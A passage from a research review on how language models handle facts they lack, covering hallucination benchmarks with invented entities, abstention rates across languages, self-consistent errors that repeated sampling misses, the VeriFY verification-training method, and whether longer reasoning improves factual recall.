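Reading the hidden states may not solve this problem either. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates false answers that have no basis in what the model has learned from those based on a strong but misleading association. Standard detectors failed on the second kind because its hidden states largely overlapped with those for true answers, which also draw on something the model has learned. A plausible example is an answer that names a film's producer when the question is about a different role, since the model has learned a real connection between the film and that person.

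## Whether models admit that they do not know

A model can answer a question even when its hidden states indicate that it doesn't know the answer. Aijaz and colleagues used Gemma-4-12B's hidden states to separate facts it knew from facts it didn't, with a ROC-AUC of 0.92. But when they asked the model their Arabic questions, 90.3% of its answers were wrong and unhedged, and it hedged or declined only 1.1% of the time.

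*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from psychology. *Monitoring* is judging how well one is doing at a task, and *control* is changing what one does as a result. A familiarity signal is part of monitoring, while saying "I don't know" is part of control. The Gemma result looks like a failure of control, but it isn't conclusive, because the model may not have been able to use a signal that the researchers' trained classifier could detect. The classifier also only had to separate the clearest cases.

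### The same collection of facts in two languages

The language of a question also affects whether a model admits ignorance. The table shows how often each model hedged on facts that it didn't know in that language:

| Model | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 70.1% | 21.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.7% | 0.1% |

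These rates are higher than those for single answers because a fact counts as hedged if the model hedged in any of its eight attempts. A model that hedged in 9% of attempts, independently each time, would hedge at least once on 53% of the facts. The grader recognised hedges from a list of 13 phrases in the two languages, so it may have missed more hedges in one language than in the other.

All five models hedged more in Arabic, and most of the gaps are large. The table covers only facts the model didn't know, so the difference is in how it responded to not knowing. Aijaz and colleagues think the pattern fits earlier evidence that fine-tuning leaves abstention uneven across languages, though the models may instead have been better at detecting gaps in their knowledge in Arabic. Either way, a closed-book check that returns "I don't know" in one language may return a guess in another.

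### Questions about things that don't exist

Asking about things that don't exist is a simple way to test whether a model admits that it doesn't know, because any specific answer is false. Several earlier benchmarks, including HalluLens, used invented concepts, but most covered few subjects or relied on names written by a language model. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) instead uses 62,411 names made by recombining parts of real ones from 17 sources.

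A program made the 36,901 terms by replacing half the words in real terms, sometimes with a blend of two other words. For example, it turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" by blending "enteric" and "macromolecule". It made the 25,510 entities by joining a common pattern such as "Battle for" to a more distinctive word such as "Wagner".

The researchers searched for every name in Dolma, an open collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded any that appeared. This removed 31,001 of 109,573 candidates, and they removed more to thin out overused patterns. A name missing from Dolma can still exist. In a sample of 2,260 names, a model with web search judged that 4.6% existed, and 6.9% had a close variant in Dolma. Excluding either group barely changed the results.

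Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each response abstained, meaning that it expressed doubt, asked for context or suggested that the user meant something else. Any other response counted as a hallucination. Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the full set. On average, they hallucinated on 16.2% of questions about whether the thing exists, 22.0% about its date, 28.7% about its place and 33.4% about its meaning.

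The models varied widely. Averaged over the four kinds of question, Gemma 3 12B hallucinated 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 7.3%. Another 17 models took smaller versions of the test. The table shows the hallucination rates of six of the 23 models on a set of 1,200 invented entities:

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When was it? | Where was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
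| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 38% | 26% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9% | 19% | 11% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 14% | 28% |

GPT-OSS 20B shows the difference between monitoring and control most clearly. It accepted only 5% of the invented entities when asked whether they existed, but gave a location for 80% when asked where they were. It could apparently have rejected most of these names, but the wording of the location question led it to answer anyway.

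Larger models weren't reliably better at admitting that they didn't know. In the Qwen 3 family, the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave a location for 33% of invented entities, the 14-billion model for 16%, and the 32-billion model for 43%. Specialist training didn't reliably help either. On invented medical terms, MedGemma 4B hallucinated 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general model it was based on, but BioMistral 7B hallucinated more often than its base model, 76% of the time compared with 67%.

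### How a verification question can pass on an error

These results matter for Chain-of-Verification because a draft can contain invented entities as well as false facts about real ones. Suppose a draft biography of Ilse Prothero says that she won the Cardigan Bay Civic Medal, and no such medal exists. The model could test the claim with either of two questions:

- **"Where was the Cardigan Bay Civic Medal first presented?"** This presupposes that the medal exists. The model answers "Aberystwyth". Nothing in that answer conflicts with the draft, so the revision keeps the medal and may add Aberystwyth as a detail.
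- **"Is there an award called the Cardigan Bay Civic Medal?"** The model answers that it knows of no such award, which gives the revision a reason to delete the claim.

If Gemini 3.6 Flash treated 100 invented medals the way it treated the invented entities in the test, about 28 would pass the first question and about 9 would pass the second. For GPT-OSS 20B, about 80 would pass the first and about 5 would pass the second. Hiding the draft from the model wouldn't remove the problem, because the models in the test never saw a draft.

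The true rates for drafts could be higher. Jung and Gonen found that models hallucinated slightly more often about names that looked more plausible, with correlations of about 0.2. A name a model invents for its own draft is likely to look plausible to that model.

Llama 3.1 8B is an exception, since it hallucinated less on questions about dates and places than on questions about existence. The scoring may explain some of this, because a reply that a medal has no recorded date counts as abstaining even though it implies the medal is real. Such a reply could still leave the medal in the revised biography.

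Asking whether the medal exists can't replace asking who received it. If the medal is real but Prothero never won it, a correct "yes" doesn't reveal the false claim. Dhuliawala and colleagues also found that models tend to agree with yes/no questions, which is another reason to check facts with open questions. It makes sense to ask first whether the medal exists, and to ask who received it only if the model recognises the medal.

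A model's reply can add errors to a draft even when it abstains. Researchers who read 64 abstaining responses found false or invented information in 17% of them. When asked about a nonexistent "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B said it didn't appear to be a well-documented event, but then described a train derailment that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. A revision step should treat such a reply as "I don't know" and ignore the rest.

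### Do invented entities stand in for rare ones?

Most obscure entities in a real draft exist, so results for invented names are useful mainly if models treat rare names similarly. Jung and Gonen tested this with eight models, using rare names that appeared at most 15 times in the Dolma corpus and common names that appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name, abstention rates for invented names correlated more strongly with those for rare names (0.777) than with those for common names (0.306).

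The models also abstained in similar ways for invented and rare names. The researchers sorted abstentions into five kinds, such as expressing doubt or asking for context, and measured how much the mix differed between groups of names. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the median difference was 0.09 between invented and rare names and 0.43 between invented and common ones.

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, found a similar link among 14 models. They asked each model 750 questions about invented people, places and other things, and 750 about obscure facts. They scored the answers for caution, avoidance of confident errors and calibration. Models that scored well on one set tended to score well on the other, with a correlation of 0.91.

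Both correlations could largely reflect each model's general readiness to abstain. They don't show that a model abstains equally often on rare and invented names, since a model could decline 80% of questions about invented names and 40% of those about rare ones and still fit the pattern. Invented names can show whether a model is willing to abstain, but not whether it abstains on the right questions, because every specific answer about an invented thing is false. Questions about obscure facts can be answered correctly, and the models in Şenol and colleagues' test gave correct, unhedged answers to 23.6% of them.

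The same study also tested whether models admit to a gap they can easily see in the prompt. The researchers gave models short documents with one value blacked out and asked for that value. In 3,624 matched pairs, the models declined or hedged 96.6% of the time when the value was hidden, and answered correctly 99.2% of the time when it was restored. Doing well on this task showed no clear link with doing well on invented entities, although 14 models are too few to rule one out.

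The software that labelled the responses also understated how often models abstained or hedged, by about 14 percentage points in a sample of 560 responses that people checked. Its scores still ranked the models in much the same order as human labels did.

### The cost of abstaining on real things

A model could get a perfect score on invented names by declining every question. Jung and Gonen therefore also asked about common concepts, and most models abstained far less often on these. But the three models that did best on invented names (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more on common concepts, so some of their success probably came from a general tendency to abstain.

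When a model checks its own drafts, this caution leads it to delete true claims. Suppose a set of drafts mentions 100 obscure awards, 20 of them invented. If the check asks a question that presupposes the award exists, 28% of the invented awards and, say, 80% of the real ones pass, leaving about 6 invented awards and 64 real ones. If it asks whether the award exists, 9% of the invented awards and, say, 60% of the real ones pass, leaving about 2 and 48. Asking about existence removes about four more invented awards, but also 16 more real ones. The figures for real awards are made up, but any check on rare entities involves a similar trade-off between removing false claims and keeping true ones.

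### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers newer models than these experiments do. It tests factual recall in business, law, health, software and other fields. The firm, which tests AI models independently, calls its measure of guessing the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

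The formula leaves out correct answers. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 18, its rate is 12/30, or 40%, although only 12% of its responses were wrong. A rate of 59% therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it didn't get right and declined the rest, not that 59% of all its answers were false.

The rates differ greatly between leading models. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the firm's figures for October and November are:

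| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly at maximum effort. Its net score, which appears to be the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67. That implies that about 12% of its responses are wrong, so it guesses on roughly 57% of the questions it can't answer (its hallucination rate). GPT-6.2 Astra, which is second for accuracy, also guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer.

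A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, scores 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. The formula also doesn't count right answers that a model withheld. Versions of Claude Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Gemini 4 Argon's net score is at most 64. Given its 4% hallucination rate, it answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly. It may know less than Claude Fable 5.2, or it may decline some questions that it would have got right, but the published rates don't show which.

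### Training a model to check itself and abstain

Training can change how readily a model abstains. A common method, *knowledge probing*, finds questions that a model answers wrongly and trains it to decline them. VeriFY, the method introduced in *Do I Really Know?*, trains the model to carry out a check before it decides. The researchers build a worked example, or *trace*, from each training question:

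1. The model writes a first answer.
2. A larger model writes a verification question, for instance by rephrasing the original or asking about the same fact from another angle.
3. The model answers the verification question without seeing its first answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the verification question and answer in the prompt.
5. The larger model judges whether the first and second answers agree. The trace ends with the answer if they do and with an abstention if they don't.

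The researchers keep a trace only if the first answer was right and the second agreed with it, or if the first was wrong and the second disagreed. They discard cases in which the model gave the same wrong answer twice, so the training contains no examples of abstaining on a repeated error.

Many of the remaining traces contain false answers, and ordinary training would teach the model to produce them. VeriFY avoids this by *masking*, or leaving chosen parts of the text out of the training loss. Suppose Prothero was born in Bangor, and a trace contains Swansea as the first answer and Cardiff as the next two. Under minimal masking, the model reads all three false answers but isn't trained to write them. It still learns to write the verification question, the judgement that the answers disagree and the final abstention. Span masking leaves out everything up to the last false answer, so the model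 is trained to write only the judgement and the abstention.

The table shows how Gemma-2-9B did on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, after different treatments. "Lost" answers are abstentions on questions that the original model had answered correctly. The self-consistency method needs no training. It samples several answers and abstains if they disagree.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Lost |
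|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% | – |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 13.4% |
| Self-consistency | 74.0% | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| VeriFY without masking | 70.5% | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| VeriFY with span masking | 74.7% | 10.0% | 4.5% |

With span masking, VeriFY cut wrong answers by more than half and right ones by only 2.3 points. VeriFY without masking is the fairest comparison with knowledge probing because their error rates are similar. It gave about six points more right answers, so it was better at choosing when to abstain. VeriFY's lead over self-consistency was small for this model but much larger for some others. With Llama-3.2-3B, self-consistency cut right answers from 63.5% to 32.1%, while VeriFY lowered them only to 62.4%.

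With masking, Gemma-2-9B gave more right answers and more wrong ones, mainly because it answered more often, and it was no more accurate overall. With span masking, the two Llama models and Gemma-3-12B gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

The abstentions in the training data have to match what the model being trained knows. Gemma-2-9B abstained on only 1.5% of questions after training on traces from Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 15.3% after training on its own traces. This may be partly because one model may know a fact that another doesn't, so an abstention copied from one can be wrong for the other.

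### Does VeriFY work on rare entities?

TriviaQA provides little evidence about rare entities. Gemma-2-9B answered 77% of its questions correctly before any training, so most of them covered facts already familiar to it. The published averages don't separate rare subjects from well-known ones.

Three other sets of questions, on which the model had not been trained, were harder for it. One way to compare the results is by the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On TriviaQA, VeriFY with span masking raised this ratio from 3.5 to 7.5, a factor of about 2.1. The table shows the same calculation for the other sets:

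| Questions | Answers right before | Answers right after | Ratio multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 44.2% | 54.3% | 1.5 |
| NQ-Open | 53.5% | 62.2% | 1.4 |
| FreshQA | 50.0% | 56.4% | 1.3 |

The training still helped, but less than on TriviaQA. HotpotQA questions combine several facts and many FreshQA questions concern facts that change, so rarity isn't the only difference. But if VeriFY did as well on rare entities as on HotpotQA, and only 20% of the model's original answers were right, about 27% of the answers the model still gave would be right.

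### Can models tell their right answers from their wrong ones?

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that abstention may have limits. In their view, models have become more accurate on simple factual questions mostly by storing more facts, not by getting better at recognising which facts they lack. They conjecture that models may be fundamentally unable to separate all their right answers from their wrong ones.

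They see the obstacle as poor discrimination rather than poor calibration. In the studies they review, ROC-AUCs mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulate a model that gets 25% of questions wrong and calculate how many right answers it would have to withhold to cut that to 5%. It would withhold 52% of them with a ROC-AUC of 0.71 and about 28% at 0.85. The share would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. They call this loss the "utility tax".

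VeriFY's results allow a rough test of this argument. If a model's confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, ROC-AUCs of 0.71 and 0.85 imply losses of 52% and 27%, close to the simulated figures. Under the same assumption, VeriFY's abstentions correspond to a ROC-AUC of about 0.88 on TriviaQA, just above the usual range, and 0.67 to 0.74 on the other three sets. So VeriFY did better than the argument suggests on questions like those it was trained on, but not on less familiar ones.

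For rare entities, a model would have to withhold a much larger share of its right answers to limit its wrong ones. Suppose it gets 16% of questions right and the rest wrong, in line with ChatGPT's score for the least-known people, and its confidence has a ROC-AUC of 0.79, the average for semantic entropy. Assuming again that the confidence scores for right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, it would have to withhold about two thirds of its right answers to cut wrong ones to 5% of all questions. It would then answer only about one question in ten, and nearly half of those answers would still be wrong.

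The claim that progress has come mainly from storing more facts is less well supported. OpenAI's SimpleQA results include a clear counterexample, in which gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini because it declined more questions, not because it knew more. The guessing rates on AA-Omniscience fit the claim better for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra than for the two Gemini 4 models.

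Poor discrimination also can't explain every failure to abstain. GPT-OSS 20B rejected 95% of invented entities when asked whether they existed, so it had usable information that it didn't use when asked where they were. Better questions or training could reduce such errors without making the model better at judging its own answers. Some researchers also think that models contain more information about truth than current methods can extract, as *Inside-Out* suggested for a minority of facts. Yona and colleagues accept that better methods may help, but doubt that any single internal signal of truth works for all rare facts.

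One proposal is for models to express uncertainty in their answers, rather than only answering plainly or declining to answer. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 are right. If it withholds them all, the user loses 60 right answers. If it states them all plainly, it misleads the user 40 times. If it says each time that it is unsure, the user gets the 60 right answers and a warning to check.

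Hedged guesses are less useful for obscure facts, where the chance of being right may be 5% rather than 60%. A hedged guess at Prothero's birthplace gives the user something to look up, but the user can't check the draft against it.

The proposal also requires only that the model's words match its internal confidence, which Yona and colleagues define by whether it would give the same answer again. A model that always says Prothero was born in Cardiff should therefore sound certain, even if she was born in Swansea. They call such errors "honest mistakes" and say only more knowledge can correct them.

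## Wrong answers that repeated sampling and longer reasoning do not expose

A model that always gives the same wrong birthplace for Ilse Prothero will pass any check that relies on disagreement between its answers. Repeated sampling exposes a guess only when the answers vary, and whether they vary depends on the question as well as on what the model knows.

### When guesses agree

A model that hasn't learned a person's birthplace may assign some probability to many towns, so its answers vary. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, expect the model's hidden states to vary too. Their score uses these states to estimate roughly how many different meanings ten answers contain. Across three older models, the score's average ROC-AUC was 0.75 to 0.78, almost the same as for semantic entropy, so using the hidden states added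 little.

Suppose a model assigns equal probability to ten towns as Prothero's birthplace. The chance that five samples all name the same town is 10 × 0.1⁵, or 0.01%. Now suppose the model gives "teacher" an 85% probability as her profession because many local councillors in its training data were teachers. The chance that all five samples are "teacher" is 0.85⁵, or 44%. The samples agree more often on her profession because the model has a strong default answer for it, even though it has no more information about her profession than about her birthplace.

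A low sampling temperature can make a default guess even harder to detect. *Temperature* controls how randomly the software picks words. At a temperature of 1 it uses the model's probabilities as they are, while at 0.5 it squares them and rescales them to add up to 1. If five other jobs share the remaining 15% equally, a temperature of 0.5 raises "teacher" from 85% to 99.4%, and five samples then agree on it 97% of the time. The ten towns remain equally likely, so repeated samples still show that the model is guessing among them.

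### Errors that repeat in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied *self-consistent errors*, wrong answers that a model repeats across independent samples. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples matched its meaning, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

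One study tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion on trivia and science questions. As the models grew, inconsistent errors became much less common, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the bigger models' mistakes, so a consistency check would miss a larger share of those mistakes.

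The researchers then measured how well several checks separate right answers from each kind of error. The table gives the range of ROC-AUCs across both question sets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The classifiers were trained on one question set and tested on the other.

| Check | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
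| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Classifier that also uses a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy does poorly almost entirely because of how it is defined. When all the samples mean the same thing, their entropy is at or near its minimum, so a right answer can hardly look more certain than a self-consistent error. The declines for P(True) and the classifiers are more informative because those checks don't compare samples. These declines suggest that self-consistent errors also resemble right answers in the model's own verdicts and hidden states.

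A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore fed one model's answer to another and combined the results of classifiers applied to both models' hidden states. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, the ROC-AUC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.825 to 0.845 with a small Llama model as the second model, and to 0.879 with the 70B model. The 70B model's hidden states alone gave 0.874, so nearly all of the larger gain came from consulting a model that probably knew more science.

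Checking with a second model is less promising for someone like Prothero, because models tend to lack the same rare facts and may also fall back on the same guess. Tan and colleagues don't report results by rarity. They suggest that self-consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training, but they leave the cause open.

### Missing knowledge, false knowledge and failed recall

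A repeated wrong answer can come from a strong default, a false fact or failed recall. Checks based on agreement, including VeriFY's trained consistency check, can't distinguish these causes, so researchers have looked for tests that can.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) isolated errors that models make despite knowing the answer. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times, and selected the questions that a model got right every time. They then changed the prompt, for instance by adding an instruction to be truthful. Gemma 2 9B had correctly called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, but answered "pentagon" when the prompt asked for correct and factual information. With the new prompts, the models got between 4% and 14% of the selected questions wrong, depending on the model, the prompt and the question set. The new prompts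 also gave one worked example instead of three, which may account for some of these errors.

When models gave wrong answers despite knowing the right ones, they did so with high certainty in 9% to 43% of cases on average, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. These confident errors were more likely than others to recur when the prompt changed. For pairs of prompts, the Jaccard overlap between the sets of confident errors was 0.13 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 to 0.14 for random sets of errors of the same size. Rewording the prompt once will therefore fail to expose some of them. Checks based on certainty did much worse on these errors than on errors in general, and classifiers that read hidden states did better on them.

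Simhi and colleagues tested whether the models had the knowledge by steering the models' hidden states towards those typical of right answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the trivia errors the models made despite knowing the answer, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions that the model had got wrong all six times. The difference supports the distinction between the two groups, although most errors in both remained. The group classed as lacking knowledge is also a mixture, since a model can answer wrongly six times because it learned a false fact or failed to recall the right one.

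*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) separates errors into two kinds by rewording the question. An error is a *semantic illusion* if some rewording, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer without adding information. It is a *confabulation* if none does and the model never expresses doubt. About ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable labels. In the paper's tests, existing correction methods worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which are also harder to detect from the model's output.

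However, a model can pass this test with a lucky guess. The two main models answered the typical semantic illusion correctly in only 13% to 17% of 30 paraphrases. A model with an independent 5% chance of guessing right on each attempt has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. The models may therefore lack some facts that the test treats as accessible. The test may also treat a fact as inaccessible when an untried paraphrase would have recovered it.

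### How a stronger association wins

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, explain failed recall as a competition between associations. In one of their prompts, the model had to choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. The model chose Clapton, but the correct answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars. Both men recorded for the label, and the researchers suggest that the model links it more strongly with Clapton.

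They write the probability of an answer as a sum over the associations that the prompt might activate:

P(answer) = Σ P(association, given the prompt) × P(answer, given the prompt and the association)

Suppose the right association always leads to Stewart and the wrong one always leads to Clapton. If the wrong association has a weight of 90%, the model will answer Clapton in 90% of samples, and five samples will all give Clapton 59% of the time. Repeated sampling would therefore often miss the error, even though the model has the knowledge it needs to answer correctly.

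Tong and colleagues tested where such preferences come from by training three models on invented facts about 50 pairs of fictional people. When one association appeared more often in the training data, the model's later answers shifted towards the person in that association. This would make a model less likely to name an obscure person whenever the question also fits someone better known.

The researchers' check removes the phrase that most affects the model's choice between two candidate answers, then measures how the choice changes. In the example, removing the record label should shift the model's choice to Stewart. When the original answer is right, removing its supporting phrase more often leaves neither candidate clearly favored. On questions about scientists, the check had an ROC-AUC of 0.910 for Llama 3.1 8B when separate tests had shown that the model had learned the relevant facts,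 compared with 0.518 for semantic entropy. On the full set, which includes many facts the model had not learned, the check's ROC-AUC fell to 0.794.

Their account suggests a different check for each cause of error. The table adds the distinction between weak and strong defaults, and the familiarity signals described earlier:

| Cause of the wrong answer | Repeated samples | Most suitable check |
|---|---|---|
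| Missing fact, no strong default | Vary | Repeated sampling or a familiarity signal |
| Missing fact, strong default | Mostly agree | A familiarity signal or outside text |
| False fact, learned well | Agree | Outside text |
| Stored fact, wrong association wins | Often agree | Rewording, or removing the misleading phrase |
| Stored fact, unstable choice of answer | Vary | Repeated sampling |

The evidence for this matching is mixed. On trivia questions, Tong and colleagues attributed 48% of the errors to false knowledge, 37% to missing knowledge and 11% to misleading associations. Removing phrases had a higher ROC-AUC (0.949) than the better evidence-based method (0.823), although this mix of errors should have made outside evidence the strongest check. The phrase-removal check uses a trained classifier, which may have learned to recognise more than misleading associations.

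### Longer reasoning about facts the model lacks

Many current models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Aijaz and colleagues varied how much gpt-oss-120B did this on about 150,000 facts from their Arabic Wikipedia collection:

| Effort | Average reasoning tokens | Known facts, Arabic | Known facts, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 73 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Medium | 359 | 14.6% | 23.2% |
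| High | 1,420 | 16.1% | 22.9% |

Using about 20 times as many reasoning tokens raised the share of known facts by 4.6 percentage points in Arabic and 1.7 in English. The results for longer reasoning are probably too favourable because nearly half of the samples reached the length limit while the model was still reasoning, and the researchers excluded facts with too few usable answers.

They also report that, in each of three models, at least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens spent on unknown facts came before a wrong answer. Much of this figure follows from the definition of "unknown". A fact counts as unknown only if at most one in eight answers is right, so at least 87.5% of the answers must be wrong. If right and wrong answers take the same number of reasoning tokens, at least 87.5% of the tokens must come before wrong answers, whatever the reasoning achieves.

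The rest of the figure reflects how rarely the models gave even the one right answer that the label allows. For the two models that always reasoned, about 91% of the unknown facts had no right answers. If the other 9% each had one right answer in eight, 98.9% of all the answers would be wrong. The token figure is therefore almost the same finding.

That figure also can't show whether reasoning helps models recall facts they would otherwise get wrong, because gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.6-35B had already reasoned before giving the answers that determined the labels. If reasoning had produced two right answers out of eight, the fact would have been labeled weak instead of unknown. The change in the share of known facts is a better test, and it shows a small benefit.

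Counting all facts, whatever their label, avoids this problem. On that count, 79% to 93% of each model's reasoning tokens came before a wrong answer. Two of the three models also reasoned about twice as long on Arabic facts they didn't know as on those they knew. Gemma-4-12B averaged 1,062 tokens on unknown facts and 561 on known ones. In some models, then, unusually long reasoning might be a sign that the model doesn't know the fact.

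### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Reasoning helps more with facts the model has stored. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, using two sets of 1,000 short factual questions. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 20.6% to 27.9% on one set and from 45.7% to 56.9% on the other.

The gains were often larger when a question counted as solved if any of up to 100 answers was right. This measure shows whether a model can produce the right answer at all, but varied guessing also raises the score. In the birthplace example, 100 guesses among ten equally likely towns would almost certainly include the right one. The researchers limited this problem in one question set by choosing kinds of question with many possible answers. Even so, a right answer among 100 helps a user only if something identifies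 it.

Part of the benefit came from extra computation. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy still reached 26.2% and 55.4%. On the harder set, more of this filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, after which the benefit declined. Breaking questions into steps was not the main source of the benefit, since most of them needed only one fact.

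Recalling related facts also helped. Without reasoning, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but it answered correctly after listing the kings in its reasoning. It also answered correctly with reasoning switched off when the researchers put the recalled facts in the prompt without the statement that gave the answer.

False recalled facts can mislead the model instead. On the harder set, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Models recall more false facts and give more wrong answers on hard questions, which explains part of the gap, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question. A model has few true facts to recall about Prothero, so reasoning about her may mostly add false ones.

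Selecting only reasoning with correct facts would have raised accuracy on the harder set from 27.9% to 31.3%. But the researchers used web search to find out which facts were correct, so this wouldn't work as a closed-book check.

Calderon and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that how much reasoning helps depends on whether the model has encoded the fact. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of those it hadn't encoded. Among encoded facts, reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare subjects and 11.3 points for popular ones, so rarity alone is no reason to expect reasoning to fail. Training may increase the benefit. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models don't reason in the best way for recall by default,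 but that reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, can teach them to do it better.

### From some reasoning to more

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 models without search and reached an apparently opposite conclusion, but most of their experiments compared some reasoning with more reasoning. When they raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to low, its share of right answers on SimpleQA rose from 20.1% to 41.4%, and its share of wrong answers fell from 24.5% to 14.9%. Qwen3-8B, which answered only about 4% of the questions correctly, gained no accuracy, perhaps because it had stored few of the facts.

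Beyond that first step, accuracy changed little for most models and wrong answers often increased. Longer reasoning mainly changed how willing the models were to answer. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers rose by 25 points as its reasoning grew more than eightfold, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers with more reasoning, but it avoided 93% of those errors by declining to answer.

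In one example, gpt-oss-20b first suggested that a researcher "maybe" received an honour in 2005, then invented supporting details and became fairly sure of the wrong year. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. They also report that wrong final answers first appeared 46% of the way through the model's reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. But the high-effort reasoning was eight times as long, so those answers appeared after about three times as many tokens, and the model didn't necessarily settle on them sooner.

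Taking a majority vote over 15 separate answers reduced errors in all five models tested this way. For GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA, 74% of the avoided errors became abstentions and 26% became right answers. Voting still misses errors that a model repeats consistently, but because the answers are generated separately, invented details in one can't influence the next.

The researchers also derive a limit on what any amount of reasoning can achieve. Reasoning only processes what is in the model and the question, so it can't add information about a fact that neither contains. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers, and the model holds I units of information about which is right. Then:

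chance of failing to give the right answer ≥ 1 − (I + ln 2) / ln m

For a birthday with 365 possible dates, the formula gives a failure rate of at least 88% when the model has no information about the date (I = 0). This lower bound is loose, since a random guess would fail 99.7% of the time, but it holds however long the model reasons. It does not limit recall of facts the model has already stored, so it is consistent with the gains in *Thinking to Recall*.

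The studies' findings therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. With a moderate amount of reasoning, a model can recall a stored fact, even a rare one, that it misses when it answers at once. Further reasoning usually adds little, and if the model never stored the fact, it mainly gives the model more chances to guess. Aijaz and colleagues found a small gain, as one would expect if the models had never stored most of the facts.

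Reasoning can help with such facts when the model has new information to work with. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions about hard-to-find information. With a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

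## Claims about events after the training data ends

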